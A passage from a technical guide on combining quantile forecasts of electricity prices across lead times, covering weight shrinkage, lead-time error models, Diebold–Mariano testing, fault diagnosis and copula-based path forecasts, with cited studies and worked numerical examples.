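| Smoothed across hours and quantiles | 1.2918 |
| Separate, with forgetting | 1.2855 |
| Smoothed, with forgetting | 1.2845 |

Only the two versions with forgetting were significantly better than equal weighting, and the best reduced the CRPS by only 0.8%. Letting the weights adapt to the market therefore mattered more than whether they were separate or shared. Smoothing also reduced the number of days with crossed quantiles, from all 554 with separate weights to 5 without forgetting and 67 with it. Berrisch and Ziel consider such smoothing reasonable for combining forecasts over several horizons, although they tested it only across the hours within each day.

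### Error quantiles as functions of lead time

A still simpler design combines the forecasts first and estimates only how the errors spread out as the lead time grows. If f̄h is the combined forecast for h days ahead, a version with a quadratic curve is

Qh(τ) = f̄h + a(τ) + b(τ) × h + c(τ) × h².

With a plain mean, this takes three coefficients per quantile, however many models and horizons there are.

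Taylor and Bunn (1999), in *Investigating improvements in the accuracy of prediction intervals for combinations of forecasts*, tested this approach on data simulated from five different processes. They combined forecasts by regression, by minimum-variance weights and by simple averaging. For each combination, they estimated points on the error distribution from theoretical formulas, from past errors, and from a quantile regression of the errors on functions of the lead time. They found that quantile regression worked best of these three estimation methods for the simple average and for distributions that were not bell-shaped. The errors came from the data used to fit the forecasts, so real forecasts may need wider intervals.

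In a companion paper on exponential smoothing, Taylor and Bunn (1999) explain that theoretical formulas for the error variance suggested using the lead time. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gives the formula for simple exponential smoothing. If σ is the standard deviation of one-step errors and α the weight on the latest observation, the variance h steps ahead is

(1 + (h − 1) × α²) × σ².

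With σ = 10 euros and α = 0.3, the standard deviation is 10 euros at one day, 12.4 euros at seven days and 19 euros at 30 days. Quantile regression can approximate growth like this without assuming that the errors are normal.

The method has also worked on real prices. Isengildina-Massa, Irwin and Good (2010), in *Quantile Regression Estimates of Confidence Intervals for WASDE Price Forecasts*, applied it to the US Department of Agriculture's monthly forecasts of the average farm price of corn, soybeans and wheat. For corn, 27 years of forecasts gave 459 errors when pooled across months, compared with 27 for each month alone. If k is the month of the forecasting cycle, starting with k = 1 in the May before harvest, the fitted corn errors, as a share of the forecast, were

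Q(0.1) = −0.267 + 0.030 × k − 0.001 × k²,

Q(0.9) = 0.236 − 0.025 × k + 0.001 × k².

In May, the 80% interval therefore ran from 24% below the forecast to 21% above it. For a forecast of $3.40 a bushel, that is $2.59 to $4.12. By October, when k = 6, the interval had narrowed to about 12% on either side of the forecast.

In a test on the last 12 years, nominal 80% intervals issued before harvest and built only from earlier errors contained the final price 78% of the time for corn, 75% for soybeans and 58% for wheat. The department's published intervals contained it 51%, 65% and 44% of the time, but they were much narrower and had no stated probability. Twelve years is a short test, and the 459 errors contain far less information than 459 independent ones would, because forecasts made in the same year are mostly affected by the same surprises.

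### Using the latest error

At very short horizons, the most useful extra input may be the latest forecast error. de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load*, studied French electricity demand, starting from quantile forecasts designed for 24 hours ahead. They adjusted each quantile as follows:

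new quantile = old quantile + a × (latest demand − its own forecast quantile) + b.

They fitted a and b separately for each quantile level and horizon. Suppose the old upper quantile is 60,000 megawatts, the latest demand was 1,000 megawatts below its own upper quantile, a is 0.8 and b is 300 megawatts. The new upper quantile is then 60,000 − 0.8 × 1,000 + 300 = 59,500 megawatts.

At horizons of a few hours, the term with a, which uses the latest error, mattered most because demand in one hour is closely related to demand in the next. Beyond 24 hours, the latest error was less useful and the constant b mattered more, since it widened the forecast as uncertainty grew. A company forecasting prices could likewise include the latest known error in its equations for short horizons and leave it out of those for longer ones.

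The same study offers little support for elaborate weights. It combined demand forecasts based on three sources of weather forecasts, fitting the weights separately for each horizon on data from 2021 and 2022. At 24 hours, the root mean squared error in 2023 was 1,085 megawatts with fitted weights and 1,097 with equal weights. In 2024, it was 961 with fitted weights and 957 with equal weights. At short horizons, one source gave much better forecasts and received more weight.

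Disagreement between the three forecasts was more useful for the tails. Compared with a single source, combining the sources reduced the pinball loss by 13% at τ = 0.01 and 9% at τ = 0.99. These reductions grew to 18% and 11% when the error variance could depend on conditions such as temperature and season, and to 21% and 17% when the variance model also included the standard deviation of the three forecasts. Adding the pool's standard deviation to the lead-time equation would similarly let its intervals vary with disagreement, but it would add one coefficient per quantile.

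### Shrinking towards equal weights

The company does not have to choose between fitted and equal weights. It can blend the two at each horizon:

blended quantile = λ × fitted quantile + (1 − λ) × equal-weight quantile.

Here λ is a share between 0 and 1, not the lasso penalty. The equal-weight quantile is the plain mean plus a constant estimated from that mean's past errors. Berrisch and Ziel's method has an option for the same kind of shrinkage, applied to the weights.

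The best λ depends on how much equal weights lose and how much estimation costs. Suppose the loss from equal weights is G per cent above that from ideal weights, and estimation error puts the fitted weights' loss C per cent above it. Close to the ideal quantile, the extra loss grows with the square of the distance. If the estimation errors average zero, the blend's extra loss is about

λ² × C + (1 − λ)² × G,

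which is smallest at λ = G / (G + C).

In the table, C is QRA's excess loss at τ = 0.95 minus the plain mean's, both from the earlier autoregression. The values of G are assumptions.

| Horizon | Extra loss, equal weights (G) | Extra loss, fitted weights (C) | Best λ | Extra loss, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 6.2% | 0.62 | 3.8% |
| 7 days | 5% | 19% | 0.21 | 4.0% |
| 14 days | 2% | 28% | 0.07 | 1.9% |

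Nobody knows G and C in practice, so the company has to choose λ by testing several values on days after those used to fit the weights. Suppose it has seven-day forecasts from five later dates, a week apart, and wants the 0.9 quantile. The last three columns show the pinball loss for three values of λ.

| Price | Fitted quantile | Equal-weight quantile | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
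| 55 | 70 | 60 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 62 | 58 | 64 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 75 | 65 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 61 | 60 | 66 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 66 | 72 | 62 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 6.3 | 4.2 | 9.1 |

The total is 4.25 at λ = 0.25 and 6.15 at λ = 0.75, so the company chooses 0.5. If the next fitted quantile is 74 euros and the equal-weight one is 66, the blend is 70. The blend beats both parts here because their worst misses fell on different dates. Five dates are far too few for a real choice, and 0.25 did almost as well.

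Using one λ for all quantile levels at a horizon makes the choice of λ less noisy. It also keeps the blended quantiles in order whenever both sets of inputs are. The fitted quantiles in the test must be ones the company could have issued at the time. For a seven-day forecast made at the end of day 300, the weights can use only forecasts made by day 293.

A cruder rule allows only λ = 0 or λ = 1. *Area-covering postprocessing of ensemble precipitation forecasts using topographical and seasonal conditions* (2019) shows why a safeguard like this is useful. One fitted correction reduced the CRPS of rainfall forecasts by 2.3% at the shortest lead time but increased it at the longer ones. Adding a preliminary test to another correction reduced the CRPS by 0.4% at the shortest lead time and by 1.7% at the longest one reported.

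### Keeping a fair record

Once the combiner is running, the company should store three sets of quantiles for every forecast date and horizon:

- QRA's quantiles, before any shrinkage
- the plain mean's quantiles, with a constant from its own past errors at that horizon
- the historical distribution, such as the quantiles of the past year's prices for the same hour

It must calculate all three from prices known on the forecast date and never revise them. As each price arrives, it scores the forecasts at each horizon and updates three plots.

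The plot of relative scores shows two ratios, QRA's average pinball loss over, say, the last 180 days divided by the plain mean's loss, and the same QRA loss divided by the historical distribution's. The coverage plot shows the share of prices below the lower limit and the share above the upper one. If the company uses the outcome date in both plots, a market shock appears on the same day at every horizon.

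The third plot shows how much the weights change. Weights on nearly identical forecasts can jump without changing the quantile much, so the company should also put today's forecasts into last month's equation and record the difference in euros between the result and today's quantile.

### Testing the difference

The Diebold–Mariano test estimates whether the average difference between two methods' losses could be due to chance. Let d be the plain mean's loss minus QRA's on each of n days. If γj is the covariance between differences j days apart, the statistic at horizon h is

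DM = average of d / √[(γ0 + 2 × (γ1 + … + γ(h−1))) / n].

Suppose QRA's seven-day loss over 180 days is 0.10 euros lower on average, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.60. Ignoring overlap gives a statistic of 2.24, above the usual critical value of 1.96. If the correlation between differences falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over seven days, the correct statistic is only 0.85, so the apparent advantage could easily be luck.

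Berrisch and Ziel also use a small-sample correction by Harvey and colleagues, which multiplies the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h × (h − 1)/n) / n].

This is 0.96 for 180 days and a seven-day horizon, but 0.51 for 60 days and a 30-day horizon. Losses in hours of the same day are also correlated, so the company should first average them into one figure per day, much as Trotta and colleagues did with their weather stations. If one method is better for months at a time, the differences can stay correlated for longer than h − 1 days, and the formula then needs more covariances.

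Monthly tests at seven horizons make 84 tests a year, so about four would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

### Diagnosing faults and falling back

The three plots are most useful together, because different faults can cause the same loss of accuracy.

| Pattern | Likely fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| QRA falls further behind the plain mean as h grows, and its quantiles jump between refits | Estimation error | Share weights across horizons or reduce λ |
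| QRA's coverage falls steadily with h, but the plain mean's does not | Equations fitted for a shorter horizon | Refit on each horizon's own outcomes, at least for the intercepts |
| Both methods lose coverage on the same date at every horizon | A change in the market | Shorten the training window or use rolling conformal recalibration |
| QRA suddenly falls behind, and its weights shift only after a delay that grows with h | Models changing places | Use equal weights until enough new outcomes arrive |
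| QRA's quantiles move on the day a supplier updates a model | A changed input | Rerun the new version over the training window and refit |
| Neither method beats the historical distribution | Little predictability left at that horizon | Use the historical distribution |

These are starting points for a check, because two faults can occur together. For example, a change in the market often changes the models' ranking as well.

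The company should weight forecasts equally at any horizon where the record is short or the pool has just changed, and switch to fitted weights only after they have outperformed equal weights on later data. It should not wait for a significant test result before abandoning QRA, because overlapping errors make even a real disadvantage hard to detect. If the best λ stays near zero for two or three successive reviews, the company can set it to zero at that horizon and keep QRA at the others. It should still calculate and score QRA's forecasts at that horizon, so that it has evidence for deciding whether to switch back.

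### Separate intervals and whole paths

Even if the interval at each horizon is perfectly calibrated, the chance that all of a week's intervals contain their prices can be much lower than the coverage of each one. For seven 90% intervals that miss independently, that chance is 0.9⁷, or 48%. It is 90% if they always miss together, and 30% in the worst case, when no two miss in the same week. Chatfield gives the same warning about separate 95% intervals for each month of a year's sales.

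The company could use a 98.6% interval for each of the seven days to cover the whole week with a probability of at least 90%, however the days depend on each other. The limits of these intervals are the 0.007 and 0.993 quantiles, which lie outside the range of the usual 99 percentiles and are very hard to estimate.

The uncertainty of a total depends on how the daily errors are correlated. If each day's price forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 10 euros, the error in the sum of seven prices has a standard deviation of 26 euros when the daily errors are independent and 70 when they are identical. Positive correlation has the opposite effect on the difference between two prices, reducing the standard deviation from 14 euros with independent errors to 6 with a correlation of 0.8.

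One solution is to fit each horizon separately and then restore the dependence between horizons with a copula, a function that describes how variables move together, separately from their individual distributions. *Gradient-Boosted Generalized Linear Models for Conditional Vine Copulas* (2024) does this for temperature forecasts at five lead times. The company could use a simpler version based on the probability integral transform (PIT). For each past forecast date, it records seven PIT values, the quantile levels at which each day's outcome fell, such as 0.90 for the first day and 0.85 for the second. Reading the new forecast's quantiles at those seven levels gives one possible path for the coming week, so 300 past dates give 300 paths.

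*From electricity prices to profits* measured the value of joint forecasts for a battery that buys power in one hour and sells it later the same day. It compared QRM, with the hours treated as independent, to a method called Multiple Split. Multiple Split repeatedly divides past days at random, fits the price model on one part and measures its errors on the other. It then adds each day's 24 errors as a block to the next day's forecasts, which preserves the links between hours. Both methods in the table average forecasts from four lengths of history, and the test covers 2022 to 2024.

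| Measure | Germany: QRM | Germany: Multiple Split | Spain: QRM | Spain: Multiple Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% price intervals | 93.6% | 94.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Coverage of 95% profit intervals | 97.3% | 94.7% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| CRPS for prices | 16.23 | 16.42 | 12.05 | 12.02 |
| CRPS for profits | 16.08 | 14.32 | 11.74 | 10.59 |
| Share of the maximum profit, no operating cost | 88.6% | 90.9% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
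| Share of the maximum profit, cost of €40/MWh | 81.0% | 85.5% | 61.6% | 67.0% |

The two methods forecast individual prices about equally well. For profits, QRM's intervals were too wide, as one would expect from treating related prices as independent, and its CRPS was 11% to 12% higher than the other method's.

The financial benefit depended on what the battery operator had to decide. With no operating cost, trading was worthwhile on almost every day, so the operator only had to pick the right hours. A simple point forecast did that about as well as Multiple Split, earning 90.4% of the maximum profit in Germany and 87.6% in Spain. With a cost of 40 euros per megawatt-hour, the operator also had to decide whether to trade at all, which depends on the probability of a loss. The point forecast then earned 83.0% and 61.4%, less than Multiple Split in both countries. Multiple Split's gains are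 probably somewhat overstated, because the study reports each probabilistic method at the risk threshold that was most profitable in the test itself.
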